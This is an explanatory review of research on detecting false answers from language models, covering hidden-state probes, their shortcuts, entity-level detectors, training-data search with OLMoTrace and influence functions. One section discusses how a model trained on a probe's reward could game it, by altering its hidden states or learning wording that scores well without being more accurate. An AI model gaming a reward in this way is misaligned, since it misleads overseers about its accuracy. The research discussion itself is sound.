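They used two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and gives its code in a standard catalogue. An answer counts as an error only if it contains a code that does not exist, so a real code for the wrong weakness would not count as an error. The second is a set of multiple-choice questions. The models were Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

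| Model and task | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, codes | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, codes | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically significant. Used alone, the hidden states did better on the codes than on the multiple-choice questions, but they added much less on the codes. A detector without access to the model's internals beat their AUROC of 0.94, which would look impressive without that comparison.

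The gains on the codes are tiny partly because the baselines were already nearly perfect. Hidden states closed about 14% of the remaining gap to a perfect score for both models on the codes, and 16% and 24% on the multiple-choice questions. The baseline also had an unusual advantage because the same invented codes could appear in the training and test data, so a classifier could learn a list of them. For Qwen, the code alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826. Li and colleagues state that they cannot tell from their data how well the detectors would work on unseen codes, where hidden states might add more.

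On the multiple-choice questions, some of the apparent gain came from text that the first baseline had left out. Llama usually explained its choice, but the baseline contained only the text of the chosen option. When Li and colleagues added the full response, the gain for Llama fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Qwen usually gave only a letter, and its gain barely changed. So hidden states carry information about errors that the combined baseline lacks, but the amount depends heavily on how thoroughly the baseline uses the visible information.

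*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* instead compared probes with a set of classifiers given only the question. A probe may predict errors well because it detects hard questions, which a classifier could also do from the wording. The study used 784 questions, written for the purpose, about well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. It included the obscure facts because a probe could otherwise score well by detecting a recent year in the question.

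For Qwen3-1.7B, a probe on the last token of the question predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best question-based classifier. The probe was 3.0 points better on questions from before the training cutoff and 2.5 points worse on the obscure ones. These differences are no larger than the normal variation between test splits. Among questions the model either got wrong or refused, the probe predicted which would happen 7.4 points more accurately than the question-based classifiers. That lead was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B it was 2.2 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

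This difference makes sense because the state that produces the first word must encode whether the model will refuse, while correctness depends on the world and the model need not represent it at all. Steering supports this account. When the study pushed Qwen's hidden state towards refusal, almost every formerly wrong answer began with a phrase typical of a refusal, such as "As of", but only about 30% became refusals. Pushing in the opposite direction left almost all the correct answers intact but turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers, so suppressing refusal did not reveal hidden facts.

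The weak result for correctness does not hold for every model. On two public question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the question-based classifiers by 24.9 and 21.3 points, compared with 4.4 and 9.6 for Qwen3-1.7B. Most of the Llama probe's lead remained when the study excluded refusals. Model size does not seem to explain the difference, since the probe for the larger Qwen3-4B led by only 5.8 points on PopQA. A possible cause is that Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions that it had been answering confidently but wrongly. The study found no equivalent step in the published accounts of Qwen3 and Gemma.

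Hidden states can also seem more revealing than they are because different models often struggle with the same questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's own representation of the question or another model's. On standard tests, the model's own representation had no advantage. They suggest that models agree so often on which questions they get right that these tests can't show whether a model's hidden states contain extra information about its own correctness. If so, a better test would compare the probes on questions that only one of the two models can answer.

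### Do probes work on other kinds of question?

Orgad and colleagues found that probes generalise only between tasks that call on similar skills, and they doubt that models have a universal signal of truthfulness. Li and colleagues point out that Orgad and colleagues' probes also had little advantage across data sets over a baseline built from the model's output scores.

Detectors can transfer well between sets of factual questions. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on general trivia, reading the hidden state before the model began its answer. They tested three families of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted whether the model would answer correctly on other knowledge data sets, and did so better than the model's stated confidence or detectors without access to hidden states. All these data sets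 mostly require recall, so the result is compatible with Orgad and colleagues' conclusion. A signal of how well a model knows a subject could transfer between these data sets without being a signal of truth.

Probes transfer between question sets much better for some models than for others. The study of confabulation and refusal trained a probe on one of its three question sets and tested it on the other two without adjustment, using a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome. For Llama 3.2 3B, the probes beat this baseline by an average of 18.9 points within a question set and 15.2 points after transfer. The probes for Gemma 2 2B also did well within a set, but after transfer they were less accurate on average than the baseline. Good results on held-out questions from the same source are therefore weak evidence of how a detector will perform on questions from elsewhere.

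### Shortcuts that can mislead a probe

Poor transfer often indicates that a probe relies on a shortcut, a property that happens to accompany errors in one data set. In Li and colleagues' experiment, for example, a classifier could succeed by memorising which invented codes are false, without using any information about how the model produced them.

Difficulty is a more general shortcut. The difficulty of a factual question often depends on how well known its subject is, and Cheang and colleagues found that they could detect many false answers using Wikipedia page views alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) examined difficulty closely, using logic puzzles instead of remembered facts. It studied Ouro-RLTT, an unusual model that runs the same layers four times for every token. A probe used the model's hidden states over the first 48 tokens of reasoning,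 before it had stated an answer, to predict whether the answer would be correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of those tokens.

Kirin then used 1,164 more questions to compare the hidden states with a baseline that also included simple facts about each question. This baseline predicted correctness about as well as the hidden states did. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised the AUROC by about 0.05, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no real improvement.

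To control for question difficulty, Kirin compared pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of the 73 pairs it had not seen, so it detects more than difficulty, at least on these puzzles. But a language model trained on only the visible text of the reasoning did about as well, which means much of the information the probe used was also in that text.

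Detectors can also use answer length as a shortcut, because models tend to write more when they have difficulty with a problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, three measures of length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.687, not far below the 0.745 for hidden states. Length was predictive partly because the labels were faulty. Kirin had originally limited answers to 224 tokens, and 60.6% counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94.2% of the answers that contained a readable result were correct. Many of the original "errors" were answers that had run out of space, so a detector that only measured length would have appeared to detect mistakes.

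A supposed forecast can also be a check of an answer the model has already given. Earlier versions of Kirin's study used the text up to the line that introduced the final answer, but an audit found that 56% of the logic answers had stated the correct conclusion before that line. Some earlier experiments also had closely related examples in both the training and test data, which inflated the scores.

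Gekhman and colleagues avoid several of these problems by comparing answers to the same question, which holds subject and difficulty constant. Most published AUROC figures come from comparing answers to different questions, where difficulty can vary. A detector that relies on difficulty may still suit a user who wants to know which answers in a mixed collection to check, but it can't show that a particular answer rests on a learned fact.

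### Detecting invented names in long answers

In most studies so far, each answer contains a single fact. A biography or legal summary may contain dozens, some true and some invented, so a single score for the whole reply is of little use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score each token as the model writes it. They looked for invented entities, such as people, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries in the text.

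They made the training data as follows:

1. They wrote more than 20,000 prompts that call for detailed answers about topics, famous people, citations and court cases, adding to an existing set called LongFact.
2. They had a model such as Llama 3.3 70B answer them.
3. Claude 4 Sonnet picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web, and labelled each one "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information".
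4. They counted the last two labels as hallucinations and gave every token the label of its entity.

The labels contain many mistakes. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In another test, Obeso and colleagues inserted 904 known errors into Wikipedia passages. The labelling system found 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It also counts "insufficient information" as a hallucination, so a true but obscure name can get the same label as an invented one. A probe trained on these labels is likely to learn to detect obscurity as well as falsity.

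The probe uses the logistic formula, but here p is the chance that a token belongs to an invented entity. The entity's score is the highest p among its tokens, because an error may be confined to a small part of a phrase, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". Obeso and colleagues therefore gradually shifted the training loss from every token to only the highest-scoring token in each entity.

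They also trained a stronger version with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable components to the model's layers. Unlike the linear probe, LoRA can change the model's output. An added penalty for such changes kept them very small in Llama 3.1 8B, and the AUROC was still 0.89.

The table shows the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B on long answers (LongFact and the medical questions of HealthBench), short trivia answers and mathematics problems. Perplexity measures how improbable an answer's words are under the model's own predictions. Semantic entropy measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning. All figures are from Obeso and colleagues.

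| Detector | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes outperformed the baselines most on long answers, where perplexity and semantic entropy worked poorly. The training data included no HealthBench questions or mathematics problems, so these results are also evidence that the probes transfer to new kinds of questions. On short answers, simpler methods sometimes worked about as well. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, the spread of the next-token probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.92 for the linear probe. None of the baselines combined several signals as Li and colleagues did, so the probes' advantage on long answers might be smaller against one that did.

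Probes trained on short answers do not transfer well to long ones. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained only on trivia had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. In the other direction, the gap was less than 0.05. The larger gap is inconvenient because short answers are much cheaper to label.

Even the detector with the best AUROC makes many errors. On LongFact, the LoRA probe for Llama 3.3 70B found 72% of the invented entities at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. At those rates, if a long answer had 100 names and dates and 20 were invented, the probe would catch about 14 of the invented ones, miss six, and flag eight of the 80 genuine ones, so more than a third of its warnings would be false alarms.

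Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop the model and answer "I don't know" when any token scored too high. They tested this on SimpleQA, where Llama 3.3 70B normally attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping risky answers made the remaining ones more accurate, but reducing false answers meaningfully also removed about half of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet reliable enough for practical use.

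Errors that involve real entities are a particular weakness. If a model writes that Obama was born in Chicago, the person and the city are both real, and only the relation between them is wrong. The labelling system sometimes marked a whole phrase for such errors, but the method was not designed for them. Associated hallucinations often have this form, and Obeso and colleagues did not report separate results for them.

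### Does the probe detect how the model produced the answer?

The probes also worked on text written by other models. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe on each of five models and tested it on answers from the other four. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on answers from the probe's own model. Probes built on larger models did better on text from all the models, and all probes found errors more easily in text from smaller models.

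This helps anyone who wants to monitor a model without access to its hidden states, but it weakens the case that these probes reveal where an answer came from. When Gemma processes a biography that Llama generated, Gemma's hidden states contain no record of whether Llama recalled the birth date or guessed it. They can reflect only the text and what Gemma has learned about the subject. A detector that works nearly as well on another model's text must rely largely on something other than the process that produced the answer. Obeso and colleagues describe the detector as picking up general features of factuality, and the advantage of larger models suggests that it uses its own model's knowledge to check the text.

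Such a detector comes closer to judging whether an answer is true than how it was produced. It can flag as false an answer that conflicts with what the reading model has learned, regardless of how the writing model arrived at it, but it may well miss a falsehood that both models learned.

### Using a probe to train the model

A probe costs far less to run than a web search, so researchers have begun to use probes to train models as well as to monitor them. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, did this with Gemma 3 12B at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The reward normally has to come from a person, a program or another language model that grades each response. Here it came from probes:

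1. As the model answers a question, one probe marks each phrase that contains a checkable claim, and a second estimates the chance that the claim is false.
2. When the second probe raises an alarm, the model gets a separate prompt in which it must maintain, retract or correct the claim.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The score is the reward.
4. Training changes the model to make well-scored responses more likely.

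Prasad and colleagues used about 20,000 prompts from Obeso and colleagues' data set. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the labels for training the probes. The four probes had AUROC scores between 0.88 and 0.94. They were also well calibrated, so when a probe gave a probability of 70%, it was right about 70% of the time.

After training, the model was 58% less likely to hallucinate, and its results on standard benchmarks stayed the same. Scoring a response with probes was about 90 times cheaper than having Gemini grade it. The 58% figure is for the trained model with probes flagging its claims, so it combines the effects of training and monitoring. We can't tell from it how much less often the model would make false claims without the probes.

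Training a model to score well on a probe can make the score a less reliable measure of accuracy. Monitoring with a probe doesn't change the model, but training on the probe's score reinforces any change that raises it, whether or not the answers become more accurate. The model's hidden states might change so that the probe no longer detects false claims. The model might also learn wording that scores well for the wrong reason, such as a confident correction that replaces one false name with another.

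Prasad and colleagues guard against the first problem by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model. Training cannot change the hidden states that this copy computes for a given response. The second problem remains, because the trained model still generates the text that the copy processes. The simplicity of the probes may help. A complex reward model can fit its training labels in many ways, some of which a model can exploit, and Prasad and colleagues argue that a small probe on existing features leaves fewer exploitable ways to fit the labels.

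The probes that monitor the model have a related problem, because training may change the hidden states they were built to read. Goodfire's summary, *Features as Rewards*, reports that the probes can still monitor the model after training, and that using them to choose the best of several candidate corrections improves the results further.

Other training set-ups have failed badly. For *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, a Stanford student project, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic puzzles with an exact check of each solution. A linear probe on the resulting model identified correct solutions almost perfectly, but when they added the probe's score to the reward, the model's performance collapsed. This result from a small model doing arithmetic may not carry over to factual answers from large models. But it shows that a probe can be nearly perfect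 before training and still be unsafe to use as a reward. Training a model this way therefore requires grading a fresh sample of its answers against an outside source and testing the probe again on those answers.

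## Does finding the answer's words in the training data show that it was learned?

Finding the answer's words in the training data doesn't, on its own, show that the model learned the answer. A match shows that the model had a chance to learn those words, but the matching text may be false or about something else, and the model may have produced the words without it. A missing match is also weak evidence that the answer wasn't learned, because a model can learn a fact in one wording and state it in another. How often the training text mentions a subject helps predict how often a model will be right about it, but doesn't show whether a particular answer is true or recalled.

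### How to find a phrase in trillions of tokens

Reading trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long. A *suffix array* avoids this by sorting the text in advance. A suffix is everything from a given token to the end of the text, so a text has as many suffixes as tokens. Take a corpus of seven tokens, "the needle was built for the fair", with positions numbered from 0. In alphabetical order, its suffixes are:

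| Row | Starts at position | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | built for the fair |
| 2 | 6 | fair |
| 3 | 4 | for the fair |
| 4 | 1 | needle was built for the fair |
| 5 | 5 | the fair |
| 6 | 0 | the needle was built for the fair |
| 7 | 2 | was built for the fair |

The suffix array is just the list of positions: 3, 6, 4, 1, 5, 0, 2. Every phrase in the corpus begins some suffix, and sorting puts suffixes with the same beginning next to each other. To find "the", a program compares it with the middle row, which starts with "needle". Since "the" comes later alphabetically, the program rules out the rows above. It keeps halving the remaining rows until it reaches rows 5 and 6, where it finds "the" twice, at positions 5 and 0. Because of this halving, searching a trillion tokens takes only about 40 steps.

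When a phrase isn't in the corpus, a single search still finds the longest opening part of it that is. For example, "the needle was painted" isn't in the corpus, but in alphabetical order it would fall between rows 6 and 7. Row 6 shares its first three words and row 7 shares none, so the longest opening part in the corpus is "the needle was".

*Infini-gram* (2024) used suffix arrays to build a public search engine over trillions of tokens. The engine can also predict the next token in a text. It finds the longest stretch at the end of the text that also occurs in the corpus, then predicts whatever came next there. These predictions were correct 47% of the time. Ordinary writing therefore overlaps heavily with any very large corpus, and some matches will turn up for almost any answer.

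### How OLMoTrace works

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMOTRACE*, used this engine to link a model's responses to its training data within seconds. They built the tool at Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes the training data of its OLMo models. For OLMo 2 32B, the tool searches all 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, including the examples used to turn the base model into a chat assistant. It works in five steps:

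1. It finds the longest spans of the response that occur word for word in the training data. Starting from each token, it looks up the longest match as described above, then drops any span that lies inside a longer one. A span can't continue past the end of a sentence.
2. It keeps the most distinctive spans, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the response. A response of 458 tokens would have at most 23.
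3. For each span, it retrieves up to ten documents that contain it, chosen at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and also merges extracts from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the prompt and the response, using a standard search formula called BM25, and colours them by relevance.

To measure distinctiveness, the tool multiplies together how common each token is in the training data:

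span score = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × …

A low score means a long span, rare words, or both. If "of" made up 2% of all tokens and "the" 4%, the span "of the" would score 0.0008. A span of two tokens with frequencies of one in 100,000 and one in 50,000 would score 0.0000000002, so the tool would give a match for that span much higher priority.

The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds on 98 conversations, whose responses averaged 458 tokens. Disk reads take up most of that time. Each token of the response needs about 40 search steps, with two reads per step, in each of the 12 parts of the index, for a total of about 960 reads. At 80,000 reads a second, the reads for a 100-token response take about 1.2 seconds.

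Many of the documents have little to do with the answer. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate their relevance, after checking that its ratings mostly agreed with a person's. It rated about 63% of the top-ranked documents and 55% of the top five as on topic. Even these may not be entailing documents, since a page can be on topic without containing the fact in the answer.

### Checking a fact and explaining a false one

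In one example, OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair". OLMoTrace found this wording in the training data and displayed ten documents containing it, many with links to the original web pages. Liu (2025), in *Going beyond open data*, the post that launched the tool, suggests that users can be more confident in such a claim if they check that the documents come from trusted sources. The evidence for the claim is then the reliability of the source, so a match with an unreliable page adds little.

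The launch post also traces a false answer. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo model gave August 2023 as the end of its training data, but its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the August date in examples from the model's later training, and Liu concludes that the model may have learned it there. Ai2 then removed text with such dates from the later training of its 32-billion-parameter model. Liu's explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require training a second version of the 13-billion-parameter model without those examples and checking whether the answer changed.

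Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a retrieved document as a cause of the response or as a citation that supports it. They assume that documents with matching wording are likely to have influenced the response, but the tool doesn't measure influence.

### Do word counts predict false answers?

A detector could count how often the words of a question or answer appear in the training data, instead of examining one match at a time. This should help, because Kandpal and colleagues found in 2023 that models are less accurate about people and things that few training documents mention.

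Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, tested the idea on two models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Both had learned from RedPajama, an open collection of 1.3 trillion tokens, which the researchers indexed with a suffix array. They cut each question into overlapping sequences of one to five tokens and averaged the counts:

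coverage = total count of all the sequences / number of sequences

For the answers, they did the same with sequences of one or two tokens, and also counted the whole answer. In the main results, they labeled any answer that didn't exactly match a reference answer a hallucination. This is broader than the definition used here, since it includes true answers in different words and outputs that state nothing.

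On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, two sets of factual questions, counts from the question had an AUROC of about 0.6. The best single signal was the answer's log-probability, the average logarithm of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens. On CoQA, where each question comes with a passage containing the answer, these counts were no use, presumably because the model doesn't need to recall anything.

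Zhang and colleagues then trained classifiers with and without the counts. The table shows accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model on sets that were half right and half wrong, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column also includes the log-probability of the question.

| Questions | Classifier | Log-probability of the answer | With counts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Small decision tree | 0.773 | 0.781 |
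| TriviaQA | Neural network | 0.776 | 0.781 |
| NQ-Open | Small decision tree | 0.588 | 0.727 |
| NQ-Open | Neural network | 0.546 | 0.588 |
| CoQA | Small decision tree | 0.712 | 0.728 |
| CoQA | Neural network | 0.707 | 0.704 |

When the classifier stays the same, adding the counts raises the score by between half a point and two points, and the scores varied by about two points between random splits of the data. The gain is also about two points over a simple cut-off on the log-probability, which scored 0.762 on TriviaQA, but part of that gain comes from using a better classifier.

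The gain on NQ-Open is larger but unstable, at 14 points for the small tree and four for the neural network. The simple cut-off scored 0.642, better than either classifier without counts, which makes the tree's 0.727 less impressive. When the researchers replaced the raw counts with a score of how predictable each sequence was, the tree did worse than with log-probability alone. Accuracy on these questions also varied by roughly 6 to 14 points between splits.

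### Why very common answers are often wrong

Answers with more matches in the training data were not always more reliable. Among moderately rare answers, those with more matches were more often right, as one would expect if the model had seen the names more often. But very common answers were often wrong.

The format of the prompts partly explains this. Each prompt contained a few examples in which "Q:" introduced a question and "A:" an answer. The model sometimes wrote "Q:" where its answer should have been, as if starting another question. It did this when asked when the Tower of London was finished and how long Venus takes to orbit the Sun. "Q:" has a high count because it is very common on the web, but it has no connection with either subject. This is the kind of generic text continuation that Saynova and colleagues separated from factual answers.

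These outputs also help explain the gain on NQ-Open. One branch of the small tree picked out 57 wrong answers by their counts, and every example that Zhang and colleagues give from that branch is "Q:". At least some of the wrong answers found this way were therefore failures to answer, which a much simpler check could have found. This makes the gain weaker evidence of whether counts can detect a false fact.

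### Predicting recall from frequency

Frequency is more informative about averages. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million scholarly works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service checked the 8,913 references the models produced and scored each from 0 to 1 on how well its details matched a real work and whether that work was on the topic. Smith co-founded the service, but the other researchers supervised its validation. In that validation, its ratings matched 94.4% of human ratings, and it never passed an invented reference as real.

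For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, the researchers fitted this formula:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the model's size in billions of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is the function that correctness probes use to turn a score into a number between 0 and 1. The formula gives these predictions:

| Model size | Climate change | School dropout prevention in rural areas |
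|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

The researchers suggest that a model stores more facts than it has room to keep apart, so the facts interfere with each other. Repeated mentions in the training data strengthen a fact, and larger models have less interference. In line with this, larger models recalled less-cited papers. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B produced had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

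Model size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in quality, and size alone explained 42%. Models of the same size still differed in quality by up to 0.23, presumably because they were trained differently. Smith and colleagues had no access to any of the models' training data, so S is a proxy for how often a topic appears in the data. The study also can't separate the effect of frequency from the effects of other differences between popular and obscure topics.

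Even a perfect version of this formula couldn't show whether a particular reference is real, because it gives every reference in a list the same prediction. The 60% refers to a model's average scores on a topic. If a 70-billion-parameter model lists ten papers on climate change, each gets 0.58, whether it is genuine or invented, so the formula's AUROC for detecting invented references within that list is exactly 0.5. A user could still use the formula to decide which lists to check most carefully.

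It also can't identify how the model produced an entry. Qwen3 8B used only 62 different surnames for the first authors of 236 references, and "Smith" appeared in all 24 topics. This looks like a heuristic for filling in a citation that would occasionally give the right name. Eight of Llama 3.2 1B's nine references on political science were to the same real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. The model had probably learned the title and was filling in the date without having learned it, so a single reference can contain both recalled and invented details.

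### Four ways a match can mislead

A true answer may not appear word for word in the training data. A model could learn Astrid Lindgren's birthplace from a biography that says "Lindgren grew up on the farm near Vimmerby where she was born", then write "Astrid Lindgren was born in Sweden". No long phrase in the answer occurs in the biography. Exact matches are also rarer than the size of these corpora suggests. Zhang and colleagues found that 21% of four-token sequences and 44% of five-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions never occur in the RedPajama data they indexed. Their index left out RedPajama's books for copyright reasons, so a count of zero doesn't prove that the models never saw a phrase.

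Computer code has the same problem, because changing a variable's name breaks an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage search that can still find a source after small edits. A neural network finds the 100 most similar pieces of code, then a comparison of short character sequences ranks them. The paper covers only near-copies, because code with larger changes may draw on many sources at once.

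A false answer can also consist entirely of common phrases. "Obama was born in Chicago" could match "Obama was born in" in one document and "was born in Chicago" in another document about somebody else. *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar case. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Olmo 3 32B for a short biography of himself, it wrongly stated that he had co-founded Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace matched the phrase "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" to a document about a man called Matt Hall, and none of the documents it displayed concerned Willison. Yet the model had correctly linked him to Datasette, his tool for exploring databases, which it must have learned somewhere. The search therefore found matches for stock phrases but failed to show a source for a true claim.

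In other cases, the matching text is wrong. If the OLMo model learned "August 2023" from its later training, it was recalling something it had learned, but the answer was false. This is the stricter case of false recall described earlier. A search can be especially helpful here because it leads to the text that needs correcting. But someone who took the match as confirmation would become more confident in a false date.

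Finally, a document can match the answer, and even state it correctly, without having influenced it. Liu and colleagues traced a step in a combinatorics problem, 10!/(4!(10 − 4)!) = 210, to identical text in OLMo's later training data. The model may have memorised the line, or it may have learned to do such calculations from thousands of other examples. Similarly, in the Space Needle example, if many pages give 1962 as the year of the fair, the model could have learned the date from any of them, including pages that word it differently. Gurioli and colleagues likewise distinguish finding a possible source from showing that a model memorised it. To find out whether a document contributed to the answer, one has to estimate its influence.

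### Which models can outsiders search?

All these searches need the training data, but few developers publish it. Liu and colleagues point out that it is often proprietary. A company could run OLMoTrace on its own model, but outsiders can't do so for the leading commercial models. Anyone can download the weights of many other models, but Willison notes that outsiders can't audit the data used to train them.

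Ai2 has continued to publish models with their data. In 2025, it announced Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, made the 5.9-trillion-token pretraining mix available to download, and connected OLMoTrace to the models in its public Playground (*Olmo 3*, 2025). *Olmo 3* names Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus as the other main examples of this openness. In May 2026, Ai2 began using computers funded by a $152 million award for open AI research, according to its *Open by design* (2026). In November 2026, it released Olmicro, five small models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 also describes how Tuhin Chakrabarty of Stony Brook University has used the search engine behind OLMoTrace to count how often phrases from AI-written books appear in large collections of text.

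However, these models are far from the most capable. When Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's later training, left the institute in 2026, he wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that fully open methods for this stage were about as far behind as they had ever been. Results from Olmo may therefore not apply to larger models, which have learned more facts and may guess less often.

Research on hidden states is also limited by missing training data. Most of those experiments used Llama, Gemma, Qwen or Mistral models, whose training data is not public, so the researchers had to estimate what a model had seen from substitutes such as Wikipedia page views. With a fully open model, they could check how many of the answers that a probe labels as recalled are entailed by a document in the training data. They could also look for cases where a name is familiar but the requested fact never appears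 in the data, to test whether the probe detects the fact or only the name.

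## Can one find the training documents that made the model give its answer?

Researchers can estimate which of hundreds of millions of training documents made an answer more likely. Many of the documents they find do not state the fact in the answer. Some only mention a person with the same first name, which suggests that the model was guessing or using a heuristic. The estimates are less reliable for any single answer, because they rest on assumptions that don't hold for large models. When researchers removed the sentences that seemed to support a set of facts and retrained the model, it still got most of those facts right.

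### The effect of leaving a document out

The most direct way to measure a document's influence is to train a model twice, once with the document and once without it, and compare how well the two models predict the answer. The comparison uses the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the answer:

influence of document z = loss on the answer without z − loss on the answer with z

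A positive value means the document supported the answer. Suppose a model gives "Sweden" a 60% probability as Lindgren's birthplace when its training text includes a certain biography, and 45% when it does not. The loss is 0.51 with the biography and 0.80 without it, so the biography's influence is 0.29.

Measuring this for every document would take one full training run per document. Influence functions, which Koh and Liang adapted from statistics to neural networks in 2017, estimate the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, derive the estimate by asking what happens if one document counts for slightly more or less in training. For a document z, an answer q and n training documents, it is:

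influence ≈ (1/n) × g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The factors have the following meanings:

- g(z) is the gradient of the loss on the document. It has one number for each weight in the model, which gives the change in that loss if the weight increases slightly. Training moves the weights in the opposite direction, so g(z) describes how the document pushed them.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. Where the curve is steep, the other documents hold a weight firmly in place, and removing one document moves it very little. Multiplying by the inverse, H⁻¹, takes this into account.
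- g(q) is the gradient of the loss on the answer. It converts the movement of the weights into a change in that loss.

The derivation relies on the average gradient being zero at the lowest point of the training loss. Removing document z leaves gradients that no longer average to zero there, so the lowest point moves by about H⁻¹g(z)/n.

In a simple example, a model has two weights and 1,000 training documents. The curvature is 4 for the first weight and 1 for the second, the weights do not interact, and g(q) is (1, 1).

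| Step | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient g(z) | (2, 0.5) | (−1, 1) |
| Divide by the curvature | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.25, 1) |
| Multiply by g(q) and add | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Divide by 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.00075 |

Leaving out document A would raise the loss on the answer by about 0.001, which would lower a probability of 50% to 49.95%. A method that ignored the curvature would multiply the gradients directly and get 2.5 for document A and zero for document B, so it would miss document B.

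### What large models do to the formula

The formula assumes that training ended at a minimum where the loss curves upwards in every direction. Developers rarely train language models that far, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The Hessian, H, may then have no inverse, or one that gives misleading results. Researchers can alter H to avoid this, but Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that with the usual repairs, the formula no longer estimates the effect of leaving a document out. H is also far too large to compute. For a model with 8 billion weights, it would have 64 quintillion entries, so every practical method uses an approximation.

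Even a perfect estimate of each document's influence would have drawbacks. Two training runs on the same documents can produce different models, and this random variation can hide the effect of one document. Leaving out one document at a time also misses the combined effect of documents that support the same fact. If 500 pages give Lindgren's birthplace, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each has an influence near zero even though the model learned the fact from them. A low influence score is therefore poor evidence that the model did not learn from a document, especially for facts that appear often in the training text.

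### Searching a whole training set

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, applied an influence method called TrackStar to a complete training set. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a public collection of web text with 365 million passages, so they knew everything the model had seen. TrackStar works in five steps:

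1. It calculates the gradient for each passage.
2. It divides each number in the gradient by that number's typical size, so that a few very large ones do not dominate.
3. It compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves how similar two gradients are.
4. It applies an approximate Hessian correction. This also reduces the weight of about 1,000 directions that the test questions have in common, such as those produced by the standard wording of the prompts.
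5. It scales the result to length 1 and compares it with the result of the same steps for the question and its answer. The more closely the two point in the same direction, the higher the score.

The compressed gradients for C4 take up 87 terabytes, but the researchers need to calculate them only once to search for any number of answers. The scaling in the last step was essential because long passages tend to have large gradients, and without scaling they often ranked highest even when they were irrelevant.

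### Passages that state the fact and passages that change the answer

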